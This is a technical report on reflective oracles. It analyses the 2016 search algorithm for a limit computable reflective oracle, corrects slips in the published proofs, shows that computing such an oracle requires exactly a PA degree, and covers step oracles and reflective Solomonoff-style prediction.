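Let S be a machine that ignores its input, counts to N, and outputs 1 at step N. The right answer to the query (S, ε, 1/2) is 1, because S always outputs 1. But at every level k below N, the algorithm cuts S off before it produces an output, so λₖ(1|ε) and λₖ(0|ε) are both 0, and the test allows any entry, including 0.

At level N, S finishes and λₙ(1|ε) = 1 with n = N, so the entry must be 1. A table whose entry started at 0 can't reach that value. If the query is q₁, its entry can rise by at most 1/4 between levels 1 and 2, 1/8 between levels 2 and 3, and so on, so by level N it is at most 1/2 − 2⁻ᴺ.

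A small correction doesn't help either. To reach 1 at level k + 1, an entry must be at least 1 − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ at level k, and the only multiple of 2⁻ᵏ in that range is 1. The entry therefore has to be 1 at every level from the start. The search must exhaust every table built on the wrong answer before it goes back to the level where the query first appeared.

The search takes a lot of work even for N = 3, as the following count, derived in the text, shows. Suppose q₁ is the query about S, and q₂ and q₃ concern machines that never halt, so the test allows any entries for them. Suppose also that the search tries smaller values first. It starts with 0 for q₁ and finds ten passing tables at level 2, with q₁ at 0 or 1/4 and q₂ at any of five values. These tables have 585 extensions at level 3, and all of them fail. The search then changes the first entry to 1/2 and rejects another 1,053 extensions. It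 changes the entry to 1, tries 3/4 at level 2, and rejects 351 more. It reaches a table at level 2 in which q₁ still has the entry 1 only after these 1,989 failures. If the search skips tables it has already explored, as Wyeth and colleagues suggest, the number of failures falls to 1,287.

If S ran forever instead, the entry 0 would never fail and would also be an acceptable answer. Nothing the search has computed by level k distinguishes this case from one in which S is about to output 1.

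### Why the search never runs out of tables

The search could fail only if every line of tables eventually reached a dead end. Leike and colleagues rule this out with the 2015 existence theorem, which provides a reflective oracle O. At each level k, rounding O's first k answers to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ gives a table that passes the test, as shown above.

Each of these tables also extends the one before it. The rounded value of an answer is within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the true value at level k and within 2⁻ᵏ⁻² at level k + 1, so the two rounded values differ by at most one and a half steps of the finer grid. Since both lie on that grid, they differ by at most one step. The roundings of O therefore form an infinite line of passing tables.

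The algorithm tests and extends tables without using O, which appears only in the proof that the search can go on forever. It may converge to a reflective oracle other than O, since the result depends on the order of the queries and the order in which the search tries extensions.

The 2016 paper gives an explicit algorithm, but its proof that the algorithm succeeds assumes the non-constructive theorem that the proof is meant to replace. The paper's description of the argument as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist is therefore too strong. The thesis calls the argument a "new proof" and relies on the same theorem.

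A weaker assumption would be enough (a derivation made in the text). For a given level k, suppose every machine on the list runs for at most k steps and stops if it makes a query outside the first k. The listed queries are answered with k unrounded probabilities. The reflectivity conditions for these shortened runs then involve only k numbers, and the finite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that some choice of numbers satisfies them. Rounding that choice at levels 1 to k gives a line of k passing tables, by the same reasoning as for O.

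There are therefore passing lines of every finite length. By König's lemma, an infinite tree in which every point has finitely many branches contains an infinite path, so there is an infinite line of passing tables. The limit of such a line is a reflective oracle, so this also proves that reflective oracles exist without using the 2015 theorem. The proof is still not constructive, because König's lemma doesn't identify an infinite path.

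### How often the guesses change

At each level, the search changes its table only finitely many times. Level 1 has three tables. If a table starts no infinite line of passing tables, then by König's lemma it starts only finitely many passing lines, so the search eventually exhausts them and never returns to that table. At least one of the three tables does start an infinite line, and once the search reaches such a table, it never leaves. The same argument then applies to the finitely many extensions at level 2 and at each later level.

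The number of changes has a bound that can be computed in advance. When a table at level k is extended, each of its k entries has at most three possible new values, and the new query has 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1. Each table therefore has at most 3ᵏ(2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1) extensions. Multiplying these numbers level by level gives a bound on the number of different paths that lead to a given level:

| Level | Possible tables | Bound on paths to this level | Exact number of paths, before testing |
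|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 25 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 729 | 3,645 | 2,223 |

The exact numbers are smaller because an entry of 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. The search never returns to a path it has abandoned, so it can change its guess at level 3 at most 3,644 times. If it also skips tables it has already explored, it tries each table at most once and can change the guess at most 728 times. Neither paper gives these figures, but they follow from the definitions. In the example with N = 3, the guess at level 2 changes 30 times before the search reaches a table in which q₁ has the right entry.

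There is no such bound on the time of the last change. Suppose a program could take any level k and return a number of steps after which the search never changes its table at that level. We could run the search for that many steps and read off the table. Each entry would be within 2⁻ᵏ of its final value, because the later changes can add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ. This would compute a reflective oracle to any precision, which is impossible. The delay arises because the search can keep a wrong answer about the machine S until level N, and no program can compute a limit on how long an arbitrary machine might run before it outputs something.

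Limit computability alone doesn't guarantee a bound on the number of changes. The theorem's proof goes beyond its statement by giving such a bound for the guesses at each level, although it is unknown when the changes will occur.

### Why the limit is reflective

Once the search has settled at every level, it has fixed an infinite sequence of tables. Each entry changes by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from level k to level k + 1, so the entries for every query converge. Let O be the oracle whose answers are these limits. The remaining step is to show that O meets the two reflectivity conditions.

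Suppose a query (T, x, p) has λ(1|x) > p when T runs with O. T's probability of outputting 1 is the sum, over all n, of its probability of outputting 1 after exactly n steps. A finite part of this sum already exceeds p, so for some m, T outputs 1 within m steps with probability greater than p. Only finitely many runs are possible in m steps, and they involve only finitely many queries.

At a high enough level, the list includes all those queries and the algorithm allows at least m steps. By then, the table's entries are close to O's answers and the withheld probability 2⁻ᵏ is close to 0. The probability of each of these runs is therefore close to its true value, so λₖ(1|x) > p from some level on. Every table in the line passes the test, so from that level on, the entry for (T, x, p) is 1 once the query is on the list. The limit is therefore 1, as the first reflectivity condition requires.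 The same argument with 0 in place of 1 proves the second condition.

So O is a reflective oracle. To approximate its answer to a query, we run the search and report the query's entry in the current table. The search may be exploring a dead end far beyond the settled levels, but the tables it visits there still extend the settled ones. The reported entries therefore converge to O's answer.

### A slip in the 2016 proof

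The published proof establishes the limit slightly differently. It first proves a lemma that λₖ(1|x) and λₖ(0|x) never decrease as the level rises, provided each table extends the one before. Since these probabilities are bounded, they converge, and the proof then shows that their limits are λ(1|x) and λ(0|x).

This lemma is false under the 2016 rule, which withholds 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from each answer. Consider a machine that makes one query and outputs the answer, and suppose that its entry for that query is 1/2 at level 1 and 1/4 at level 2. This is a permitted extension. If the machine finishes within one step, it outputs 1 with probability 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 at level 1, but with probability 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8 at level 2. (A realistic machine needs more steps, but the same drop occurs at higher levels.)

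An entry can fall by 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ from one level to the next, so the amount withheld must shrink by at least that much. Under the 2016 rule, it shrinks from 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ to 2⁻ᵏ⁻², a reduction of only 2⁻ᵏ⁻². If the rule withholds 2⁻ᵏ, the amount shrinks by exactly 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, which is enough. The proof of the lemma in the 2016 paper already uses 2⁻ᵏ in its inequality, which contradicts the rule stated a page earlier, and the thesis repeats the mismatch. Wyeth and colleagues state the rule with 2⁻ᵏ, which makes the lemma correct.

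The larger amount also covers a second gap (the rest of this subsection is derived in the text). Both papers state that each table in the final line is within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the limiting oracle, but the permitted changes can add up to twice that. For example, the liar's entries 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on converge to 1/2, so the entry at level 3 is off by 1/8, while 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ is 1/16. For λₖ to be an underestimate, the rule has to withhold at least the entry's largest possible error, and 2⁻ᵏ is always enough.

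The theorem holds without the lemma, because the argument in the previous subsection doesn't use it and works for any withheld amount that shrinks to 0. The roundings of a reflective oracle also pass the test under the 2016 rule, because their entries are within 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ of the true values. So the original algorithm converges to a reflective oracle too. Its test is somewhat stricter. For the liar, the 2016 rule rejects every entry except 1/2 as soon as the machine has time to finish.

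The correction restores the guarantee that if the evidence at one level forces an answer, it forces the same answer in every later extension. The probabilities found with a table in the final line are also lower bounds on the limiting oracle's probabilities.

### Step oracles and larger alphabets

The oracle from the 2016 search meets the general definition, so its answers about a machine that may loop can be inconsistent, like the answers about M in the first section.

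Wyeth and colleagues modify the search to produce a step reflective oracle, whose answers switch from 1 to 0 at a single threshold. They also allow machines to output symbols from any finite alphabet. Each query is now whether the machine outputs a given symbol a with probability greater than p. The thresholds qₐ for a given machine and input must sum to 1.

Their version of the test keeps the two reflectivity conditions, applied to each symbol separately, and adds two groups of requirements. The first group requires that, for every machine, input and symbol, the entries never increase as p increases and at most one entry lies strictly between 0 and 1. This excludes the inconsistent answers about M.

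The second group constrains two sums over the symbols. The first sum adds, for each symbol, the largest listed p at which the entry is 1, or 0 if there is none, and must be at most 1. The second adds, for each symbol, the smallest listed p at which the entry is 0, or 1 if there is none, and must be at least 1.

For example, suppose a machine never halts and the alphabet is a, b and c. The two reflectivity conditions allow any answers about this machine. But a table that answers 1 at p = 1/2 for all three symbols implies that each has a probability of at least 1/2. These probabilities sum to at least 3/2, so the table fails. A table that answers 0 at p = 1/4 for all three symbols also fails, because it implies a sum of at most 3/4.

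An algorithm can check these extra requirements by going through the list once for each symbol. A rounded step reflective oracle always meets them. Its entries are 1 below the threshold and 0 above it, and only the entry at the threshold can have another value. Every p with entry 1 is at most qₐ and every p with entry 0 is at least qₐ, so the sums fall on the correct sides of 1.

The limit then has the right form because an entry strictly between 0 and 1 can't return to 0 or 1 at any finite level. At level k, such an entry is at least 2⁻ᵏ away from both, and its changes over any finite number of later levels add up to less than 2⁻ᵏ. So once an intermediate entry appears for some machine, input and symbol, it stays at the same p, and every other entry for that combination must remain at 0 or 1. As the list grows to include every rational p, the largest p with entry 1 and the smallest p with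 entry 0 approach the same number, the threshold qₐ. The sum over symbols of the largest p with entry 1 never exceeds 1, and the sum of the smallest p with entry 0 is never below 1. Since both sums have the same limit, the thresholds sum to exactly 1.

The search still relies on the existence theorem, so the existence theorem must be extended to match. Wyeth and colleagues adapt the fixed-point proof from 2015. Their "eval" table gives each machine a list of probabilities, one for each symbol, that sum to 1. Correcting the table replaces a list with a weighted average of other lists or, when the machine halts, with a list containing a single 1. The new list always sums to 1, so the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem still applies.

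With a step oracle, completing a semimeasure no longer requires the expected value of a random limit. Kusum adopts the step definition and cites the 2016 theorem and its extension as proof that a reflective oracle can be limit computable.

Larger alphabets matter for games, in which players may have more than two actions and receive observations from a separate set of symbols. A player's program should output an action, and the environment's program should output an observation. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for both kinds of program, because separate oracles would not work: each would have to answer questions about programs that use the other. They require the oracle's thresholds to sum to 1 within each set of symbols. If a player's program outputs an observation, the oracle treats the probability of that output as lost to non-halting and redistributes it among the player's actions.

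## Between computable and the halting problem

No algorithm computes a reflective oracle, but a halting oracle can compute at least one, because some reflective oracle is limit computable. The power required is strictly between computable and the halting problem, and is exactly that of a PA degree. Logicians had studied PA degrees for decades before reflective oracles were introduced.

### The halting corollary and its missing condition

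Leike and colleagues state as a corollary of their 2016 theorem that reflective oracles are not halting oracles. They mean that there is no machine T such that, for every program p and every reflective oracle, T outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if p halts and below 1/2 if p does not halt.

As worded, this claim is false. Let T run p and output 1 if p halts. Then T outputs 1 with probability 1 if p halts and with probability 0 if p runs forever, so it meets both requirements without using the oracle. However, T is useless as a halting test because it never outputs an answer for programs that run forever.

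The error is in the first step of the proof, which assumes that the oracle answers 0 to the query (T, p, 1/2) whenever p never halts. Reflectivity forces this answer only if T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2. The corollary therefore needs the stronger condition that T outputs 0 with probability above 1/2 on programs that never halt. Requiring T to always halt would also be enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* repeats the original wording and proof.

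With the stronger condition, the proof works. Suppose that such a T exists, and let O be a limit computable reflective oracle.

1. On the query (T, p, 1/2), O answers 1 with certainty if p halts and 0 with certainty if it does not. A machine with access to O can therefore solve the halting problem without error.
2. Since O is limit computable, a machine that can solve the halting problem can compute any of O's probabilities to any precision.
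3. Let T′ be a machine that uses steps 1 and 2 to compute the probability that O answers 1 to the query (T′, ε, 1/2), with an error of less than 1/3. T′ outputs 0 if the result is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

T′ always halts, and it only makes oracle calls whose answers are certain, so it outputs the same bit on every run. As in the proof that no reflective oracle is computable, O must return this bit with certainty, but T′ outputs the opposite of what O returns. This is a contradiction, so T does not exist.

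The only fact this proof uses about the halting problem is that a solution to it is enough to compute O. The same argument works for any set A (a derivation made in the text): if A is enough to compute O to any precision, no machine with access to O can decide A. Taking A to be computable shows that O is not computable, and taking A to be the halting problem shows that no limit computable reflective oracle solves the halting problem.

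### Where the information goes

According to Leike and colleagues, the corollary holds because randomization removes enough information from the oracle's answers to make halting undecidable. The 2016 search for a reflective oracle illustrates this loss (the rest of this subsection is derived in the text). At each level, the search settles on one final table of proposed answers. These final tables solve the halting problem, even though the oracle they converge to does not.

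Given a program e, let D be a machine that first runs e. If e halts after N steps, D runs the search for N steps and looks up the current entry for the query (D, ε, 1/2). Let k be the position of this query in the list, and assume k is at least 2. D outputs 0 if the search has reached level k and the entry is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

Suppose the search had already settled at level k after N steps. If the entry was above 1/2, it was at least 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ. Later changes can lower it by at most 2⁻ᵏ in total, so its limit is at least 1/2. But D outputs 0 in this case, so the limit has to be 0. If the entry was 1/2 or less, its limit is at most 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ, which is below 1. But D then outputs 1, so the limit has to be 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so if e halts at all, it halts before the search settles at level k.

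Anyone who has the final tables up to level k can find out when that happens by running the search until it reaches those tables. The search never returns to a path it has abandoned, so at that point it has settled. They then run e for the same number of steps. If e has not halted by then, it never will.

The oracle's answers do not determine the final tables. For the liar's query, one line of entries converges to 1/2 from below and another from above. The limiting oracle answers the query with a fair coin flip in both cases, so a machine that consults it can't determine which line of tables the search followed.

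### What every reflective oracle can do

A reflective oracle is still stronger than any algorithm. This can be shown with ordinary programs that make no oracle calls, use no random bits and output 0 or 1 if they halt. On queries with p = 1/2, the oracle answers with certainty about the programs that halt, giving 1 for those that output 1 and 0 for those that output 0. It can answer in any way about programs that never halt. Its answers therefore separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0.

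Jessica Taylor defines an arbitration oracle as a device that assigns a fixed bit to every program that outputs a bit if it halts. The assigned bit must match the program's output if the program halts, and can be either 0 or 1 if it doesn't. Two arbitration oracles can therefore disagree only about programs that never halt. No algorithm can do this, because a program could run the algorithm on itself and output the opposite bit. Arbitration oracles exist because they only answer questions about ordinary programs, which cannot call the oracle and contradict it.

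This power is enough to complete Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the natural numbers. A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and complete if it proves or refutes every sentence in its language. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as strengthened by Rosser, no algorithm can produce a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. A machine with a reflective oracle can produce one by going through all sentences in order and deciding whether to accept each sentence φ or its negation:

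1. It writes a program that searches for a contradiction in two theories at once. One consists of the axioms, the sentences accepted so far and φ. The other has the negation of φ in place of φ.
2. The program outputs 0 if it first finds a contradiction in the theory with φ, and 1 if it first finds one in the theory with the negation.
3. The machine queries the oracle about this program at p = 1/2. It accepts φ if the answer is 1 and the negation of φ if the answer is 0.

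If the theory built so far is consistent, adding φ and adding its negation cannot both lead to a contradiction. If adding φ leads to one, the program outputs 0, so the oracle answers 0 and the machine accepts the negation. If adding the negation leads to one, the machine accepts φ. If neither does, the program runs forever, and the oracle can answer either way, even at random, without causing a contradiction. The theory therefore stays consistent at every step, assuming Peano arithmetic is consistent.

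The finished theory decides whether each program halts, but unlike a halting oracle, it may be wrong about some of them. If a program halts, Peano arithmetic proves that it does, so the theory contains the right answer. If a program runs forever and Peano arithmetic can't prove this, the machine may accept the false sentence that the program halts, and the theory will still be consistent.

A set of numbers has PA degree if a machine with access to the set can compute a complete consistent extension of Peano arithmetic. Because a reflective oracle may answer at random, the machine above can produce a different theory on each run. We can remove the randomness if we know the oracle's probabilities to within 1/4, by counting an estimate above 1/2 as the answer 1 and any other estimate as 0. Any set that can compute a reflective oracle therefore has PA degree.

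### A PA degree is enough

Conversely, every set of PA degree computes a reflective oracle. The proof below uses standard theorems of computability theory.

The tables in the 2016 search can be arranged as a tree whose nodes are finite sequences of passing tables, each table extending the one before. Each node has finitely many possible continuations, which an algorithm can list. The tree has infinite paths, each of which converges to a reflective oracle. Computing a reflective oracle therefore amounts to following a path up the tree without entering a branch that eventually ends.

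The halting oracle could identify the branches that end, but an arbitration oracle is enough to avoid them. Suppose a and b are two continuations of the current line. A program explores the tree above both and outputs 1 if it first finds that the part above b is finite, or 0 if it first finds that the part above a is finite. We keep a if the arbitration oracle answers 1 about this program, and b if it answers 0.

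If only one of two continuations is a dead end, this rule keeps the other. If neither is, the program never halts, and either choice works. With more than two continuations, the rule compares the first two, then compares the one it kept with the next, and so on. At least one continuation has an infinite path above it. Once the rule reaches such a continuation, it can't replace it with a dead end, so the one it keeps at the end also has an infinite path above it.

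Repeating this at every level produces an infinite path. The entries at level k are within 2⁻ᵏ of their limits, so the path gives the oracle's probabilities to any precision. An arbitration oracle can therefore compute a reflective oracle, and any set of PA degree can act as an arbitration oracle. Together with the lower bound, this shows that a set can compute a reflective oracle if and only if it has PA degree. The result also holds for step reflective oracles, because the stricter test devised by Wyeth and colleagues produces a tree of the same kind.

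Paths through the tree can differ greatly in power. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved in 1972 that every infinite tree of this kind has a low path, a result called the low basis theorem. A path is low if a halting oracle can decide which programs halt when given access to the path.

The proof goes through all programs that can consult a path. For each one, it considers the points of the remaining tree at which the program has not yet halted, when it can read only the path up to that point and run for as many steps as that part is long. If there are infinitely many such points, the proof discards all the others, so the program never halts on any remaining path. If there are only finitely many, the program halts on every remaining path, and the proof discards nothing. A halting oracle can distinguish the two cases, because if the number is finite, an exhaustive search would eventually confirm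 it. The tree stays infinite throughout, so some path survives every step. A halting oracle can repeat these steps to learn which programs halt with access to that path.

The theorem, applied to the tree of tables, gives a low path that computes a reflective oracle. The path is limit computable because a halting oracle can find its entries. But it does not solve the halting problem. If it did, the halting problem for programs with access to the path would be at least as hard as the halting problem for programs with a halting oracle. No halting oracle can solve the latter, so the path would not be low.

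The low path therefore improves on the 2016 search. Both lead to a limit computable reflective oracle, but only the final tables from the 2016 search solve the halting problem.

### Completing programs that use the oracle

An arbitration oracle A supplies a bit for every ordinary program that never halts. It can't do the same for programs that call A, because such a program could query A about itself and output the opposite bit. A reflective oracle can complete the programs that use it, but it assigns them probabilities instead of definite bits.

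*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (SamEisenstat, 2017) states this ability as a "totalizing" lemma. A computable procedure converts any machine with access to a reflective oracle into one that outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1. The new machine is at least as likely as the original to output each bit. The construction is essentially the one from the first section, in which a machine runs the binary search and stops at a random stage.

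The lemma gives a list f₀, f₁, f₂, … of all functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1] that machines with the oracle can compute. A machine computes such a function f if it always halts and outputs 1 with probability f(n) on input n. Each fᵢ(n) is the probability that the i-th machine, after conversion, outputs 1 on input n. No function is missing, because conversion preserves the output probabilities of machines that already halted with probability 1. A machine with the oracle can also compute fᵢ(n) from i and n.

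For ordinary programs that never loop, a diagonal argument rules out such a list. With the oracle, the same argument produces no contradiction. Let g(n) = 1 − fₙ(n). A machine with the oracle can compute g, so g is on the list as some fᵢ. Then fᵢ(i) = 1 − fᵢ(i), so fᵢ(i) = 1/2, which is the probability the liar must have. If the functions took only the values 0 and 1, the equation would have no solution.

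Lawvere's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to operations other than 1 − x. Suppose a map assigns to each point of a space X a function from X to Y, and every suitable function from X to Y is assigned to some point. Then every suitable map from Y to itself has a fixed point. Every continuous map from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point. Scott Garrabrant posed the converse problem of whether there is a topological space X with a continuous map from X onto the space of all continuous functions from X to [0, 1].

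SamEisenstat answers this "in spirit" by replacing continuity with computability relative to a reflective oracle. The original topological question remained open. A second theorem strengthens the first. If a machine with the oracle can compute another list e₀, e₁, e₂, … of functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1], then fₙ = eₙ for some n. The proof combines the totalizing lemma with Kleene's recursion theorem.

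The post also derives Brouwer's theorem that every continuous map h from an m-dimensional cube to itself has a fixed point. For m = 1, the argument takes a reflective oracle strong enough to compute h and defines g(n) = h(fₙ(n)). Then g is fᵢ for some i, so g(i) = h(g(i)). For larger m, the argument uses m functions from the list at once. As the post acknowledges, the derivation is circular, because the existence proof for reflective oracles relies on Kakutani's theorem, a generalization of Brouwer's. The derivation does show that a reflective oracle already contains the fixed points that the existence proof had to assume.

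### Why a reflective oracle is not equivalent to any set

A reflective oracle doesn't fit the usual measure of uncomputability, the Turing degree, because it can answer questions about itself. A Turing degree is a class of sets that can compute one another. A real-valued object has a Turing degree if there is a set A such that both A is enough to compute the object to any precision and some program can recover A from any list of approximations to the object.

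No reflective oracle O has a Turing degree in this sense (derived in the text). A machine with access to O can compute O's probabilities. For any query, let N be the machine that submits it and outputs the answer. N always halts, so a binary search with queries about N converges to the probability that O answers 1. The machine can therefore produce a list of approximations to O. If O had a degree, given by a set A, the machine could recover A from this list. But O can be computed from A, and no machine with access to O can decide a set from which O can be computed.

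Other real-valued objects behave the same way. *A Randomness Test Formalism for Neutral Measures and Beyond* (2026) notes that probability measures need not have well-defined Turing degrees, although they always have enumeration degrees. An enumeration degree describes what a program can list when given a list of facts in arbitrary order. For a measure, these facts could be all the true statements that some probability is above or below some rational number.

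Kusum handles the difficulty with a convention from computable analysis. A "name" of a measure is a function that gives a rational approximation for any history and precision. One measure is computable from another only if a single program converts every name of the second into some name of the first. Under this convention, the lower bound means that every name of a reflective oracle has PA degree, but different names may lead to different extensions of Peano arithmetic.

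### Reflective oracles that are not limit computable

The tree has no strongest path. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a machine T that never halts. The reflectivity conditions don't constrain the oracle's answers about T, so for each input we can choose any threshold between 0 and 1. T makes no oracle calls, so the oracle's answers about other machines don't affect it. The existence theorem then guarantees that we can answer all the other queries so that the whole oracle is reflective.

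For example, let T's threshold on input n be 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 otherwise. Querying (T, n, 1/2) then determines whether the n-th program halts, so this reflective oracle solves the halting problem and, by the argument for the corollary, is not limit computable. If the thresholds instead encode which sentences of arithmetic are true, the oracle lies outside the arithmetical hierarchy. SamEisenstat obtains arbitrarily strong oracles another way, by repeating the construction of a reflective oracle with programs that can also call some other oracle, chosen in advance.

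These examples clarify the phrase "every reflective oracle" in the corollary. With the right condition added, the corollary means that no single method solves the halting problem with whatever reflective oracle it is given, although some reflective oracles do solve it.

The thresholds can also encode a probability measure. Given a measure μ, let T's threshold on input x be μ(1|x), the probability that the next bit is 1 after x, with an arbitrary threshold if x has probability 0. The completion of T is then μ. Wyeth and colleagues point out that every measure on infinite binary sequences is therefore computable with some reflective oracle. But a single oracle can make only countably many measures computable, because there are only countably many machines.

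Weak oracles can also fail to be limit computable (a derivation from standard theorems). Another theorem in the 1972 paper by Jockusch and Soare gives a path through the tree that has computable upper bounds in the following sense. If a program can use the path to compute a function from numbers to numbers, some ordinary program computes an upper bound on that function. This path can't solve the halting problem. If it could, a program using it could compute, for each n, the longest running time of the halting programs among the first n, and no ordinary program computes an upper bound on that function.

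The oracle O at the end of this path is not limit computable either. Suppose a computable sequence of guesses converged to O. A program with access to the path could then compute how long to wait, after stage n, until the guesses for the first n queries are within 2⁻ⁿ of the true values, up to a small error. An ordinary program, without access to the path, would also be able to compute an upper bound on this wait. A standard compactness argument shows that such a bound would make O computable, which is impossible.

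### Measures that every reflective oracle computes

Every measure is computable with some reflective oracle, so Wyeth and colleagues ask which measures are computable with all of them. They prove that every computable measure is. For a computable measure ν, a machine given a string x can estimate ν(x1)/ν(x) and output 1 with that probability. If ν(x) = 0, the machine may never halt, and different oracles may complete its output distribution differently. But every continuation of x then has probability 0 anyway, so the same machine yields ν with every reflective oracle.

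They leave open whether any other measures have this property. The following argument, derived in this report, shows that none do. It adapts cone avoidance, a method from logic for finding a path through a tree that does not compute a chosen set. The adaptation is needed because a measure may not be equivalent to any set.

Let μ be a measure that no algorithm computes. We want to build a step reflective oracle with which no machine has μ as its completion. We list all machines as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, and build a line of tables in stages. We call a finite line live if it is part of some infinite line of passing tables. At stage i, we extend the current live line to a longer live line that rules out μ as the completion of Tᵢ.

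The tables determine completions to any precision. A binary search can estimate the completed probability of a string x within 2⁻ⁿ using the oracle's answers to finitely many queries. At a high enough level, the table has an entry for each of these queries, and each entry is within 1/4 of its limit. If an entry is above 1/2, its limit is above 0, so the threshold is at least p. Otherwise its limit is below 1, so the threshold is at most p. Every line that reaches this level therefore gives an estimate, and if the line is live, the estimate is correct for every reflective oracle it can lead to.

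If some live extension of the current line gives an estimate for some string x that differs from μ(x) by more than 2⁻ⁿ, we choose that extension. The completion of Tᵢ is then not μ, whichever oracle the line leads to, and stage i is finished.

Such an extension must exist, because otherwise an algorithm could compute μ. Assume that all live extensions give estimates within 2⁻ⁿ of μ(x), for every x and n. The algorithm has the current finite line built into it, and computes μ(x) as follows:

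1. It lists all extensions of the current line up to the level needed for precision 2⁻ⁿ, together with their estimates.
2. It explores the tree above these extensions and removes each one that turns out to be a dead end.
3. It stops when all the remaining estimates are within 2 · 2⁻ⁿ of one another, and returns any of them.

The algorithm stops because all dead ends eventually disappear and the live extensions give estimates within 2 · 2⁻ⁿ of one another. When it stops, at least one remaining extension is live, and its estimate is within 2⁻ⁿ of μ(x). The returned value is therefore within 3 · 2⁻ⁿ of μ(x), even though the algorithm cannot recognize which extensions are live. Since n can be arbitrarily large, the algorithm computes μ, which contradicts the choice of μ.

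Every stage can therefore be completed. Together, the stages produce an infinite line of passing tables that converges to a reflective oracle. No machine with this oracle has μ as its completion, so the measures common to all reflective oracles are exactly the computable ones.

The argument can rule out countably many measures at once by giving each pair of a measure and a machine its own stage. For any reflective oracle O₁, only countably many measures are computable with O₁ but not without an oracle, so the construction gives a second reflective oracle, O₂, that computes none of them. Any measure that both O₁ and O₂ compute is therefore computable without an oracle.

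This matters when reflective oracles are used in game theory, where the results of Wyeth and colleagues assume that all players consult the same oracle. They call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify for people. The construction of O₂ also works for strategies, which are probabilities of actions given a history. If one player used O₁ and the other used O₂, the first player could exactly represent only the second player's computable strategies.

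## Predictors and strategies that become limit computable

For any limit computable reflective oracle O that meets the step definition, the completed output probabilities of every machine that uses O are also in Δ2. These include the forecasts of an ideal predictor and the moves of players in equilibrium.

The reflective class is the set of completions of all machines that query O. A program can list its members, which is not possible for the computable measures. The program only has to list the machines T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, because every machine has a completion, whether or not it halts. The list includes every measure whose next-bit probabilities a machine can compute with O, since a machine can sample from those probabilities and completion leaves the resulting measure unchanged.

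### A mixture inside its own class

Let μₙ be the completion of Tₙ. The mixture ξ(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ μₙ(x) is also in the class. A machine with O can compute ξ(x) to within 2⁻ᵏ by computing the first k + 1 terms closely enough and ignoring the rest, which add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The class contains the fair-coin measure, so ξ(x) is never 0. The machine can therefore compute the ratio ξ(x1)/ξ(x) and output 1 with that probability.

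The mixture also dominates every member ν of the class, meaning that ξ(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every string x, where the constant c > 0 is the weight of ν. Dominance limits how much better any member can predict than the mixture. A predictor's log loss on a sequence is the sum of −log₂ of the probabilities it gave to the bits that occurred. If ν has weight 2⁻²⁰, the mixture's log loss exceeds that of ν by at most 20 bits on a sequence of any length.

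Solomonoff induction uses different weights, which are smaller for hypotheses whose shortest programs are longer. These weights are only lower semicomputable, and they add up to less than 1. A machine can approximate the weighted sum Σ w_ν ν(x) from below, but prediction requires a ratio of two such sums, and underestimating the denominator leads to overestimating the ratio.

Wyeth and colleagues avoid the problem with a machine Q that refers to its own source code. Let ζ be the completion of Q. On input x, Q outputs the bit a with probability Σ w_ν ν(xa) / ζ(x). Q can approximate the numerator from below. It finds the denominator to any precision by binary search, using queries that include its own description, and never has to run itself.

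The same induction shows that these probabilities are valid and that ζ dominates the class. Suppose ζ(x) ≥ Σ w_ν ν(x), which is true for the empty string because the weights sum to at most 1. Then Q's probabilities for 0 and 1 sum to at most 1, a check that Wyeth and colleagues leave implicit. Completion never lowers a probability, so ζ(xa) is at least ζ(x) times Q's probability of a. That product equals Σ w_ν ν(xa), so the inequality also holds for xa.

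### Between Δ1 and Δ2

Wyeth and colleagues place the reflective class between Δ1 and Δ2. For any choice of reflective oracle, the class contains every computable measure. If the oracle is limit computable, as O is, all members of the class have limit computable conditional probabilities.

To prove the upper bound, we run the binary search for a completed probability on a machine with a halting oracle. The machine computes each of O's answers to within 1/4, which is precise enough to choose a correct half at every step. It can therefore compute the completed probability to any precision, so the probability is limit computable.

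The reflective class is strictly larger than the class of computable measures because no computable predictor dominates all computable measures. Suppose one did. A program could then build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, it would compute the predictor's probability of a 1 to within 0.1, then choose 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The predictor gives every chosen bit a probability of at most 0.6, so it gives the first t bits a probability of at most 0.6ᵗ. The sequence is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is also computable. By dominance, the predictor must give the first t bits a probability of at least some constant c > 0 for every t, which is a contradiction because 0.6ᵗ tends to 0.

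Some measures with limit computable conditional probabilities are not in the reflective class (derived in the text). Consider the measure that gives probability 1 to the sequence whose n-th bit indicates whether the n-th program halts. If this measure were in the class, a machine with O could solve the halting problem by computing each conditional probability to within 1/3 and reading off the bit. No machine can do this with a limit computable reflective oracle.

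### Ordinary Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor M gives a string x the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x, where a program of length l has weight 2⁻ˡ. It dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. If a computable measure generates the data, and a predictor that uses this measure makes E errors, then M makes E + O(√E) errors in expectation.

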